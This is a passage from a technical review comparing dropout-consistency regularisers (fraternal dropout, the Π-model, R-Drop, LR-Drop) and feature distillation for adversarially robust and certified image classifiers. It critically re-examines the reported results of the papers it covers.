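and the factor of four can come down to two. For the ReLU unit with four masks, the fraternal penalty is $2\times(7-1)=12$. The original bound would allow 28 and the tighter one 14. The two penalties differ only by a factor of two when there is no gap, as with the scores of the cat-and-dog network. Otherwise ELD penalises the gap as well, while fraternal dropout has no term for it and can affect it only indirectly.

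### The Π-model

Laine and Aila had published a close relative of fraternal dropout in 2016, the Π-model. They built it for semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training examples have labels. The Π-model also runs the network twice and penalises the difference between the two predictions. Since this penalty needs no labels, unlabelled examples can contribute to it. (The idea may be older still: Żołna and colleagues found a similar penalty in the code for a 2013 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, who do not discuss it in the paper itself.)

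The Π-model applies the cross-entropy loss to only one of the two passes, whereas fraternal dropout applies it to both. Laine and Aila also vary the penalty's weight during training, because a large weight early on can trap the network in a degenerate solution. Żołna and colleagues, who had labels for every example in their language experiments, did not run into this problem and kept the weight constant.

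To isolate the effect of the second cross-entropy term, *Fraternal Dropout* tests the Π-model on the Penn Treebank with a constant weight on the consistency term. Fraternal dropout converged much faster than the Π-model and ended at a similar perplexity. The paper attributes the faster convergence to more network weights receiving a useful update at each step. The networks also drop individual weights, and a dropped weight gets no update from that pass. At a drop rate of one half, a weight misses the update half the time with one pass and a quarter of the time with two.

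On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 41,000 unlabelled images, fraternal dropout reached 79.1% test accuracy and the Π-model reached 78.5%. The reported spreads are 0.37 and 0.46 points, so Żołna and colleagues reasonably call the result a tie. Without the unlabelled images, fraternal dropout scored 77.6%, compared with 76.9% for ordinary dropout and 77.1% for no dropout.

### Results in language modelling

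The main tests used the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, a larger collection of English text. The network was a three-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. "Fine-tuning" in this table means a second round of training on the same text, starting from the trained network. The figures are test perplexities (lower is better).

| Data | Fine-tuning | Ordinary dropout | Fraternal dropout |
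|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | No | 58.8 | 58.0 |
| Penn Treebank | Yes | 57.3 | 56.8 |
| WikiText-2 | No | 66.0 | 65.3 |
| WikiText-2 | Yes | 65.8 | 64.1 |

The Penn Treebank gain is smaller than it looks in the table. Żołna and colleagues trained the baseline ten times with different random seeds, without fine-tuning, and got an average test perplexity of 58.32 and a best of 58.05. Measured against that average, fraternal dropout improved perplexity by about 0.3 instead of 0.8, and it barely beat the best baseline run. The WikiText-2 result comes from a single training run.

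Besides adding the penalty, Żołna and colleagues halved the batch size, switched off two other regularisers and trained for longer before changing optimiser. A separate experiment on a one-layer LSTM gives a cleaner comparison because it kept the network and training settings the same. Fraternal dropout and ELD reached similar validation perplexities in that experiment, both much lower than the baseline's, and fraternal dropout converged faster.

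Żołna and colleagues also ran the same random search over settings for fraternal dropout and ELD. Fourteen of the 203 fraternal dropout runs beat the baseline, compared with six of the 208 ELD runs. The best runs of the two methods tied, but the ten best runs averaged a validation perplexity of 59.9 for fraternal dropout and 60.5 for ELD. Fraternal dropout may be easier to tune, but the counts are small enough that chance could explain much of the difference.

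A network can also reduce the squared distance by making all its scores smaller, without the sub-models agreeing any better in relative terms, and this shrinkage could account for some of the benefit. Żołna and colleagues tested this by penalising the size of the scores alone, and separately the size of the LSTM's activations and their change from one word to the next. They tuned each penalty, and fraternal dropout still gave the lowest perplexity.

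### How R-Drop works

R-Drop trains on the outputs after the softmax. Liang and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Initialise the network's weights.
2. Repeat the next five steps until training converges.
3. Draw a batch of examples, each with an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$.
4. Put every input into the batch twice and run the batch through the network. Dropout draws a separate mask for each copy, so the run yields two output distributions, $P_1$ and $P_2$, for each example.
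5. Add up the cross-entropy losses of the two outputs.
6. Compute the KL divergence between the outputs in both directions and take the average.
7. Update the weights to reduce the combined loss.

For one example, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_1(y\mid x)-\log P_2(y\mid x)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1\|P_2)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2\|P_1)\Big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. R-Drop adds the two cross-entropy losses, whereas fraternal dropout averages them, so $\alpha=5$ in R-Drop corresponds to a weight of 2.5 relative to the average loss.

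Suppose a classifier has three classes, and the first is correct. One sub-model outputs the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the other (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Their cross-entropy losses are 0.357 and 0.693, which add up to 1.050. The KL divergence is 0.085 in one direction and 0.092 in the other, an average of 0.0886. With $\alpha=5$, the combined loss is $1.050+5\times0.0886=1.493$.

To follow the update, let the training step change each sub-model's scores directly, by 0.1 times the gradient. (In a real network the step changes the shared weights, so the two outputs cannot move independently.)

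| | Before the step | After, without the KL term | After, with $\alpha=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class, first sub-model | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Correct class, second sub-model | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Average KL divergence | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.035 |

Ordinary training makes both sub-models slightly more confident in the correct class but leaves most of their disagreement in place. R-Drop's KL term pulls each output towards the other, so the second sub-model gains much more confidence, while the first loses a little even though it was right.

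### R-Drop's gains in accuracy

Liang and colleagues ran most of their detailed experiments on German-to-English translation with IWSLT14, a set of about 170,000 sentence pairs. They used a Transformer, the attention-based architecture behind most current language models. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation.

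| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 34.64 |
| Ordinary dropout, batch size doubled | 34.93 |
| Two passes, no KL term | 34.93 |
| R-Drop, $\alpha=1$ | 36.05 |
| R-Drop, $\alpha=3$ | 36.85 |
| R-Drop, $\alpha=5$ | 37.25 |
| R-Drop, $\alpha=7$ | 37.20 |
| R-Drop, $\alpha=10$ | 36.95 |
| R-Drop with three passes | 37.30 |

The second pass accounts for only 0.29 points of the improvement, and the KL term for the other 2.32. A third pass adds almost nothing. The sweep over $\alpha$ appears to use test scores, which would normally inflate the best result, but here even the worst setting beats ordinary dropout by 1.4 points.

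Other variations made less difference or did harm. When Liang and colleagues applied R-Drop only at every second, fifth or tenth step, training converged faster but soon overfitted. Giving the two passes different dropout rates was no better than using the usual rate of 0.3 for both. R-Drop still scored 36.48 with half the units dropped in each pass.

A single R-Drop network did better than an ensemble of six ordinary Transformers. Liang and colleagues trained the six from different random seeds and combined their predictions, which raised BLEU from 34.78 to 36.92. (The baseline in this experiment is slightly above the 34.64 in the table.) The ensemble also needs all six networks at test time.

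The gains on other tasks were smaller. The next table includes GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, and ImageNet, 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. ViT, the Vision Transformer, cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. ROUGE-1 measures the word overlap between a generated summary and a human-written one.

| Task | Network | Measure | Ordinary training | R-Drop |
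|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT translation, average of eight | Transformer | BLEU | 32.44 | 34.68 |
| WMT14 English–German | Transformer | BLEU | 29.12 | 30.91 |
| WMT14 English–French | Transformer | BLEU | 42.69 | 43.95 |
| WikiText-103 | Transformer | Perplexity | 26.62 | 24.94 |
| WikiText-103 | Adaptive Input Transformer | Perplexity | 18.87 | 18.07 |
| News summaries | BART | ROUGE-1 | 44.16 | 44.51 |
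| GLUE, average of eight | BERT-base | Score | 82.85 | 84.06 |
| GLUE, average of eight | RoBERTa-large | Score | 88.93 | 89.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | Accuracy (%) | 92.64 | 93.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/16 | Accuracy (%) | 93.44 | 93.85 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | Accuracy (%) | 83.97 | 84.38 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | Accuracy (%) | 85.15 | 85.57 |

The image results are the most relevant to clean accuracy as robustness researchers measure it. On CIFAR-100, R-Drop reduced the smaller ViT's errors by about 9%, or 65 fewer errors on the 10,000 test images. On ImageNet, it reduced them by less than 3%. Liang and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary across repeated runs, though all four comparisons favour R-Drop.

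Liang and colleagues applied R-Drop to the image networks only during fine-tuning, after all of them had been pre-trained on 14 million other images. BART, BERT and RoBERTa were also pre-trained. The translation networks were trained from scratch, often on little data, and gained the most, likely because of overfitting. For English to German, the gain was 2.15 points on the small IWSLT set and 1.79 on WMT14, which has 4.5 million sentence pairs. For English to French, it was 2.1 points on the smaller set and 1.26 on the larger one, which has 36 million pairs. The networks trained on the larger sets were also larger, so the amount of data may not be the only cause.

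The best $\alpha$ varies widely between tasks. Liang and colleagues used 5 for translation, 0.6 for images and between 0.1 and 1 for GLUE. On MNLI, a GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.48% at $\alpha=0.5$ to 82.27% at $\alpha=1.5$. Ordinary BERT-base scored 83.8% in the main experiment, so too strong a penalty can probably lower accuracy by more than R-Drop normally raises it. Liang and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ separately for each GLUE task and reported scores on the development sets, so the GLUE gains may be somewhat smaller on fresh data.

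### The training cost

Liang and colleagues call R-Drop's extra computation negligible, but their baseline already uses a doubled batch. A step takes about 10 milliseconds with R-Drop and 9 with that baseline. Compared with ordinary training at the original batch size, R-Drop processes twice as many inputs per step.

The R-Drop paper also reports a fairer comparison, in which each R-Drop batch had half as many distinct examples. After 10 minutes of training on IWSLT14, the ordinary Transformer had a BLEU score of 27.14 and R-Drop 16.06. After an hour the scores were 34.18 and 33.61. R-Drop was ahead at 90 minutes, with 34.91 against 34.54, and reached 36.39 after 300 minutes. R-Drop therefore takes little extra time to match the baseline, but several times as long to reach its full gain.

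### Squared distance and KL divergence

Liang and colleagues give three reasons why R-Drop should be better than the earlier methods. They say that "Fraternal Dropout" proved that comparing two sub-models is better, that ELD is less efficient because it sends gradients through only one pass, and that both earlier methods penalise distances between hidden states, which are too far removed from the training objective.

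Żołna and colleagues proved less than Liang and colleagues credit them with. Their inequality relates the sizes of the two penalties but does not show which gives better predictions. In their experiments, fraternal dropout converged faster than ELD, but the best runs of the two methods had the same perplexity. Liang and colleagues still cite this work as their reason for leaving ELD out of their comparison, so they have no direct evidence that R-Drop is more accurate than ELD.

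The argument about gradients has better support, at least for training speed. Fraternal dropout converged faster than ELD and the Π-model, neither of which trains both passes on the correct answers. But the benefit seems to depend on both passes using dropout, since Żołna and colleagues got worse results when they trained ELD's full model on the correct answers too.

The claim about hidden states is mistaken, and Liang and colleagues kept it in the published NeurIPS version. Fraternal dropout compares the scores that enter the softmax. ELD, as Ma and colleagues define it for classifiers, compares the probabilities that come out, as R-Drop does. The remaining difference between fraternal dropout and R-Drop is how they measure disagreement.

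This difference can be large. Adding the two directions of the KL divergence cancels the softmax's normalising terms, so that with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ from the two passes, R-Drop's penalty before multiplication by $\alpha$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \big(P_{1,k}-P_{2,k}\big)\big(z_{1,k}-z_{2,k}\big)$$

Fraternal dropout sums $(z_{1,k}-z_{2,k})^2$ instead. R-Drop replaces one of the two score differences with a difference in probability, so it penalises a difference in scores only if that difference changes the predicted probabilities.

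| Scores, first pass | Scores, second pass | Squared distance | R-Drop penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | 25 | 0.033 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |

In the first row, both sub-models assign nearly all the probability to the same class (0.9999 and 0.987). The squared distance is by far the largest here, but the R-Drop penalty is smaller than in the second row, where one sub-model favours a class and the other favours none. In the third row, the two sets of scores differ only by a constant, which does not change the softmax, so the probabilities are identical.

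The contrast should matter most for tasks with many possible outputs. A translation model scores thousands of words at each position, and nearly all of them have a negligible probability. Squared distance gives all those scores the same weight, so much of the penalty may go to words that neither sub-model would choose. KL divergence concentrates on the plausible ones. No experiment by Liang and colleagues tests this explanation directly, but it fits their comparison of the two methods:

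| Method | Image accuracy (%) | IWSLT14 German–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.1 | 34.78 |
| Fraternal dropout | 77.6 | 35.04 |
| R-Drop | 78.13 | 37.25 |

R-Drop beats fraternal dropout by 2.2 BLEU points in translation but by only half a percentage point on images. Both methods train two sub-models on the correct answers, so the translation result is good evidence for R-Drop's penalty. Its main weakness is that Liang and colleagues don't report tuning the fraternal penalty for translation. Fraternal dropout might have scored higher with better tuning, although R-Drop reached 36.05 BLEU even at its worst setting.

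The image result is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues call the dataset CIFAR-10 in their text and CIFAR-100 in their table. It is probably CIFAR-10, because the scores of 77.1 and 77.6 match those that Żołna and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 for a network without dropout and for fraternal dropout, both trained on just 4,000 labelled images. Liang and colleagues may have copied these scores from the earlier paper. If so, R-Drop's lead is only slightly larger than the 0.35-point spread in the fraternal dropout result, and the comparison shows little about training on the full dataset. Liang and colleagues also lowered $\alpha$ along with the learning rate for this test, while fraternal dropout had no such adjustment.

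R-Drop differs from fraternal dropout both in using KL divergence and in comparing probabilities, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two choices. Penalising the squared distance between two sub-models' probabilities would help to separate them, but neither group tested this on these tasks. R-Drop does use squared distance for one GLUE task, STS-B, where the answer is a number and there are no class probabilities to compare, so it is in effect fraternal dropout on that task. It raised the STS-B score from 89.3 to 89.6 with BERT-base and from 92.4 to 92.5 with RoBERTa-large, less than the average gain over all eight tasks.

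### R-Drop in later comparisons

*Quantum-Inspired Fidelity-based Divergence* (2025) also reports gains from R-Drop, though smaller ones than Liang and colleagues found. Averaged over five GLUE tasks, R-Drop gained 0.7 points with BERT-base, 0.7 with RoBERTa-large and 0.3 with ELECTRA-large. (The paper gives BERT-base an average of 78.2 with R-Drop and 77.2 without, but the individual task scores average 78.0 and 77.3.) On the same five tasks, the gains that Liang and colleagues report average 1.2 points for BERT-base and 1.1 for RoBERTa-large.

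*Quantum-Inspired Fidelity-based Divergence* also replaces the KL divergence with a similarity measure from quantum physics, which has the advantage of being bounded. The two penalties performed almost equally well: with ELECTRA-large, the new penalty averaged 87.0 and R-Drop 86.9, and with RoBERTa-large both rounded to 86.6. So the exact formula for comparing output probabilities may matter little, at least for fine-tuning language models.

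*AttentionDrop* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2025) reports higher accuracy for R-Drop than for ordinary dropout or DropConnect, which drops individual weights instead of units. On CIFAR-10, dropout scored 93.5%, DropConnect 93.8% and R-Drop 94.1%. On CIFAR-100, they scored 74.2%, 74.5% and 75.0%. The paper's own method, which adds noise to a Transformer's attention scores, reached 94.8% and 75.6%. The version with these scores also includes a KL penalty between two noisy passes, so it partly derives from R-Drop. Without that penalty, the better of the paper's two kinds of noise scored 94.5% and 75.3%. These differences are small and deserve caution, since the results table gives no spread over repeated runs.

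In *PerNodeDrop*, Omathil (2025) criticises the extra computation the second pass requires and suggests that forcing two sub-models to agree may make their internal representations redundant. His experiments on CIFAR-10 and news articles compare his method with dropout, DropConnect and similar techniques, but not with R-Drop, so they do not show whether R-Drop would have done better or worse.

The most recent result suggests that R-Drop does not always help. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes a model that labels private information in text. Its developers averaged the ordinary losses of the two passes and gave the KL penalty a weight of 1 relative to that average. At this strength, R-Drop improved an intermediate version by 0.6 points of F1, a score that combines the share of correct labels the model finds with the share of its labels that are correct.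 When the developers added R-Drop at the same strength to a later version of the training procedure, F1 fell by 0.5 points (95% interval −0.80 to −0.20) on 1,267 documents in twenty languages, and they left it out. The two tests used different documents and weighted the languages differently, so the change in training procedure may not explain the whole reversal.

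## Matching internal features: feature distillation

Feature distillation trains a student to match a teacher's features in one or more hidden layers, whereas fraternal dropout and R-Drop act on outputs. The abbreviation "FD" can be confusing because Liang and colleagues use it for fraternal dropout in the R-Drop paper. *Feature Distillation* is also the title of an unrelated 2019 paper, which uses JPEG compression to remove adversarial changes from images before classification.

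### The loss and what it constrains

Split a network into a feature map $h$, which turns an input into the activations of a chosen layer, and a head $g$, which turns those activations into scores. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gives the simplest form of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(g(h(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|h(x)-h^{t}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

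Here $h^t(x)$ is the teacher's features on the same input. The subtraction requires vectors of equal length, so if the student's layer has fewer units than the teacher's, a small trainable layer $r$, called the projection, maps the student's features to the teacher's size. The penalty then becomes $\|r(h(x))-h^t(x)\|_2^2$. Matching several layers means summing one such penalty per layer.

A feature penalty can be nonzero even when an output penalty is zero. The last hidden layer of the cat-and-dog network has the values 1 and 0.5, which add up to a score of 1.5 for "cat". Suppose a second network has the values 0.5 and 1 in that layer and also adds them. Both full models give "cat" a probability of 0.82, so any penalty on their outputs is zero, but the feature penalty is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. The difference in features affects the outputs when dropout keeps only the first unit and doubles its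 value. The scores are then 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.73.

In a realistic network, an output penalty leaves far more feature differences unpenalised. If the last hidden layer has 512 units, there are ten classes, and the teacher and student have the same output weights, their features can differ in at least 503 independent directions without changing the class probabilities.

Some of those differences are harmless, though. The second network may be the first with its two units swapped. The full models then give the same output on every input, and the feature penalty applies to a difference that does not matter. A projection that swaps the units back would remove the penalty. Matching features also does not guarantee matching outputs, because the student's head can still turn good features into wrong answers, so the loss keeps its cross-entropy term.

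### LR-Drop

*Layer-wise Regularized Dropout for Neural Language Models* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies feature distillation to dropout. Like R-Drop, LR-Drop runs each example through two sub-models, but it trains them to produce similar features in every Transformer layer as well as similar outputs. The two sub-models have the same dimensions, so LR-Drop needs no projection to compare their features.

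In each layer it compares the hidden states, which are a vector of activations for every word, and the attention matrices. An attention matrix has one row and one column per word, and each entry is the weight that one word gives to another when the layer combines information. A layer has several of these matrices, one for each attention head. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hidden}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attention}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{output}}$$

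The first and last terms are the same as in R-Drop, so setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to zero recovers R-Drop. The hidden-state and attention terms are mean squared differences. By the same algebra as for fraternal dropout, the expected value of the hidden-state term is twice the mask variance of the hidden states, divided by the number of entries. LR-Drop therefore penalises mask variance throughout the network, whereas R-Drop affects it only through the output.

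To see which terms matter, Ni and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained BERT-base on the eight GLUE tasks:

| Training | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 82.85 |
| R-Drop (output term only) | 84.06 |
| LR-Drop without the output term | 84.26 |
| LR-Drop without the hidden-state term | 84.21 |
| LR-Drop without the attention term | 84.30 |
| LR-Drop, all terms | 84.55 |

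The output term alone raises the average by 1.21 points and the two internal terms alone by 1.41, but all three together raise it by only 1.70. Most of the benefit of agreement inside the network therefore seems to overlap with what R-Drop already gains from agreement at the output.

LR-Drop beats R-Drop by 0.49 points with BERT-base, 0.68 with RoBERTa-large and 0.65 with ELECTRA-large. Its lead averages 0.67 BLEU points over eight IWSLT translation tasks and is 0.07 ROUGE-1 points in news summarisation. Ni and colleagues averaged five runs and report that the differences are statistically significant. But their R-Drop scores for BERT, RoBERTa, BART and the translation average match those of Liang and colleagues to the second decimal, so they probably copied them instead of training R-Drop again. They also chose three penalty weights for each GLUE task, while R-Drop has only one to tune.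 Copied baseline scores and extra tuning could both account for part of a half-point lead.

When trained on 1,000 film-review sentences, BERT-base had an accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 54.1% with R-Drop and 55.0% with LR-Drop. These gains are weak evidence that either method helps on small training sets, because the task has only two answers and all three scores are close to chance. With 32,000 sentences, the scores were 89.2%, 89.6% and 90.1%. Ni and colleagues did not test any of their networks against adversarial attacks, so LR-Drop's effect on robust accuracy is unknown.

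### Learning from a robust teacher

Robustness researchers use feature distillation with a separate teacher that has already been adversarially trained. None of their losses discussed here contains a dropout mask, and LR-Drop is the only feature-matching method in this section that depends on dropout.

A student can agree with a robust teacher without becoming robust itself. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained students in four ways on CIFAR-10, using the same seven-layer convolutional architecture for teacher and student. The teacher always saw the original image. The table gives percentages for the 8/255 limit, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. The harmonic means are calculated from the other two columns.

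| Network | Clean | Robust | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (adversarial training with PGD) | 78.95 | 42.48 | 55.2 |
| Student matches outputs, on original images only | 81.32 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Student matches outputs, on altered images | 77.08 | 41.64 | 54.1 |
| Student matches outputs, on both (RSLAD) | 76.47 | 42.38 | 54.5 |
| Student matches features, on altered images | 78.95 | 37.49 | 50.8 |

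The first student was trained to match a robust network on unaltered images and had almost no robustness afterwards. Even when the two networks agree on those images, the student's outputs can be quite different on images 8/255 away. For all the students that did inherit robustness, training included altered images.

Feature matching preserved the teacher's clean accuracy exactly but lost five points of robust accuracy. It did not have this weakness at the smaller limit of 2/255, where it reached 89.52% clean and 73.55% robust accuracy, and the highest harmonic mean of the five networks. However, the feature-matching student learned from the true labels as well as the teacher's features, whereas the others learned from the teacher's output probabilities, so the labels may account for part of the difference in results.

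### Two teachers and an information bottleneck

A robust teacher usually has lower clean accuracy than one with ordinary training, so Takahashi and colleagues add a second teacher trained the ordinary way, called the clean teacher. They hope the student can learn from the strengths of both.

They start from a 2023 method by Kuang and colleagues, information bottleneck distillation (IBD). The information bottleneck is a principle for choosing an internal representation $Z$ of an input $X$ that predicts the label $Y$:

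$$\max\; I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(X;Z)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term rewards a representation for predicting the label, and the second penalises it for retaining any other information about the input. Ideally, an attacker's changes would affect only the information that the representation discards.

Mutual information is very hard to compute in a deep network, so IBD replaces both terms with distillation losses. The first becomes cross-entropy against the teacher's output probabilities, and the second becomes a distance between student and teacher features. This is a sensible distillation loss, but it is only loosely connected to the original principle, because copying a teacher's features compresses the input only as far as the teacher did.

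The fuller of the two new versions, Joint Distillation, trains the student as follows:

1. Train two large networks in advance, one on ordinary images and one adversarially. For CIFAR-10 both are wide residual networks with 46 million weights, and the student is a smaller residual network with 11 million.
2. For each training image $x$, run ten steps of PGD within 8/255 to get an altered image $x'$.
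3. Run $x$ through the clean teacher and the student, and $x'$ through the robust teacher and the student.
4. Compute the student's cross-entropy against the clean teacher's probabilities on $x$, with weight 0.1, and against the robust teacher's probabilities on $x'$, with weight 0.9.
5. Convert the features of the student and teachers to a common shape. For every pairing of a teacher layer $i$ with a student layer $j$, compute the squared difference and multiply it by a learned attention weight $a_{ij}$, which determines how strongly that pair of layers has to match.
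6. Add up these differences, again with weight 0.1 for the clean teacher and 0.9 for the robust one, multiply the total by 0.8 and add it to the loss from step 4.
7. Update the student to reduce the combined loss.

The simpler version, Double Distillation, takes output probabilities from both teachers but features only from the robust teacher. The next table compares both versions with IBD and three other methods. B-MTARD also has two teachers but matches only their outputs.

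| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | Harmonic mean | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.40 | 47.76 | 60.7 | 56.21 | 25.48 | 35.1 |
| RSLAD | 83.40 | 51.49 | 63.7 | 58.05 | 28.39 | 38.1 |
| B-MTARD | 89.52 | 45.12 | 60.0 | 65.25 | 23.06 | 34.1 |
| IBD | 83.62 | 51.78 | 64.0 | 58.28 | 29.04 | 38.8 |
| Double Distillation | 84.08 | 51.69 | 64.0 | 59.09 | 28.26 | 38.2 |
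| Joint Distillation | 84.02 | 51.89 | 64.2 | 59.45 | 28.79 | 38.8 |

(Takahashi and colleagues print 62.91 as RSLAD's harmonic mean on CIFAR-10. That is the value for the method one row above it in their table; RSLAD's own accuracies give 63.67.)

Joint Distillation clearly beats plain adversarial training on both kinds of accuracy, but its advantage over the single-teacher method, IBD, is much less certain. On CIFAR-10 the harmonic means are 64.16 for Joint Distillation and 63.96 for IBD, but IBD reached 64.19 when Takahashi and colleagues gave slightly more weight to clean images (0.15 instead of 0.1). On CIFAR-100 the margin is 0.03. They report no repeated runs, and differences this small could easily come from the random seed.

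The clean teacher seems to raise clean accuracy. With identical training settings, Joint Distillation's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.77 points higher than IBD's, and its robust accuracy was the same. Under a second set of settings, its clean accuracy was 0.76 points higher, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.39 points lower. Adding B-MTARD's automatic balancing between the teachers raised clean accuracy to 86.77% but lowered robust accuracy to 47.14%, a worse trade-off by the harmonic mean.

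A larger student benefits more from two teachers. With a student of 21 million weights, Joint Distillation reached 85.08% clean and 53.36% robust accuracy, against 83.93% and 53.52% for IBD. With a student of one million weights, it was 0.7 points better than IBD on clean images but 0.7 points worse under attack, which gave it a lower harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy. The second teacher also makes training take about 1.5 times as long.

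It is harder to tell what the features contribute, because Takahashi and colleagues never train without the feature term. They did remove the attention weights, so that every pair of layers counted equally. Joint Distillation's accuracy under AutoAttack then fell by half a point, while IBD's rose by 0.1.

### Features compared with outputs

One way to judge the feature term is to compare Joint Distillation with a recent method that ignores features. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds two altered copies of each image within the same limit, one for the student and one for the teacher. The search pushes the student's output on its copy as far as possible from the teacher's output on the other, without raising the teacher's loss on its copy above its loss on the original image. Training then moves the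 student's output on its copy towards the teacher's outputs on both copies.

Their ResNet-18 student reached 82.96% clean and 52.46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 56.93% and 28.49% on CIFAR-100. The teachers differ from those of Takahashi and colleagues, so the raw figures are not directly comparable, but both groups also trained RSLAD, and on CIFAR-10 both measured exactly 51.49% for it under AutoAttack. Relative to RSLAD, the changes in percentage points are:

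| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Distillation (features and outputs) | +0.62 | +0.40 | +1.40 | +0.40 |
| Li and colleagues (outputs only) | −0.02 | +0.97 | +0.38 | +0.49 |

Joint Distillation gains more clean accuracy, while the output-only method gains more robust accuracy. Joint Distillation's advantage in clean accuracy could come from the clean teacher alone, without any contribution from feature matching. Either way, a student can reach this level of robustness without matching any hidden activations.

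The best evidence for matching features comes from certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a computer can prove. A verifier tries to prove that no change to an image within the allowed limit can alter its classification, and certified accuracy is the share of test images for which it succeeds. Certified training makes this easier by computing lower and upper bounds on each unit's output and penalising the worst case, but it usually reduces clean accuracy substantially.

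De Palma reduced that loss by adding a penalty that keeps the student's features close to those of an adversarially trained teacher. The student's features are computed from a mixture of the attacked image and the worst-case limits, and the teacher's from the original image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, averaged over six runs, clean accuracy rose from 79.83% to 81.59%, accuracy under AutoAttack from 69.03% to 70.62% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. All three gains are larger than the run-to-run variation. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy, from 54.13% to 55.18%, is larger than that variation.

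The choice of layer to match also matters. Moving the penalty one layer earlier cut certified accuracy from 64.60% to 63.11%, perhaps because more of the student then trained without the teacher's guidance. Matching scores instead of features gave 63.65%. De Palma suggests that features carry more information and let the student learn a different head. Each result comes from a single run, and he tuned the settings on the test images, as others in this field do.

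Matteo Melis and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about certified accuracy. In their comparison at 2/255, De Palma's method got 59.80%, while their own, which matches outputs on attacked images, got 65.20%. However, they used settings chosen for their own method, and De Palma's method reaches 64.60% with his settings. Accuracy under AutoAttack fits their earlier experiment better, with feature matching ahead at 2/255 (69.97% against 68.38%) and slightly behind at 8/255 (35.69% against 36.46%). Feature matching had higher clean accuracy at both limits. On present evidence, it mostly protects clean accuracy, and it transfers robustness less well than output matching when larger perturbations are allowed.

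### Whether the teacher's weaknesses pass to the student

A non-robust teacher can make a student less robust than it would be with no teacher. When De Palma replaced the adversarially trained teacher with an ordinary one, the student's clean accuracy hardly changed, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% of a student trained without a teacher.

A student can also inherit its teacher's overfitting. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines while it keeps rising on the training images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) distilled a network into a new network with the same architecture. A teacher saved at its peak robust test accuracy reduced the student's overfitting, while a teacher saved at the end of training made it worse.

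More surprisingly, a teacher can do harm by being too robust. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) describes several highly robust teachers that fail to pass their robustness on through existing methods. Lee and Chung trace the problem to images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks with six methods, and under attack all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For a much larger network the number was 1,559, so a large teacher can be confident about thousands of images that a small student cannot classify robustly.

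Lee and Chung's theory explains why the teacher's confidence hurts the student. Suppose an image has a robust feature that the student cannot represent, so the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.5. The gradient on the student's score for that class is its own probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher's probability is also 0.5, the gradient is zero and the student doesn't update on the image. If the teacher's probability is 0.99, the gradient is −0.49, and the student can follow it only by memorising the noise in that image. This noise doesn't help on new images, and it eventually outweighs the robust features the student did learn. Lee and Chung therefore recommend choosing a teacher that is uncertain about the images its student can't learn.

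Their analysis covers only output matching, but De Palma has one feature-matching result that agrees with it. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, he tried a residual network as the teacher. It beat his usual teacher by nearly four points on both clean and PGD accuracy, yet its student did worse, with 43.03% clean and 26.09% certified accuracy, compared with 44.08% and 27.40% for the usual teacher's student. The new teacher also had a different architecture from the student and a shorter training schedule, so its strength may not be why the student did worse.

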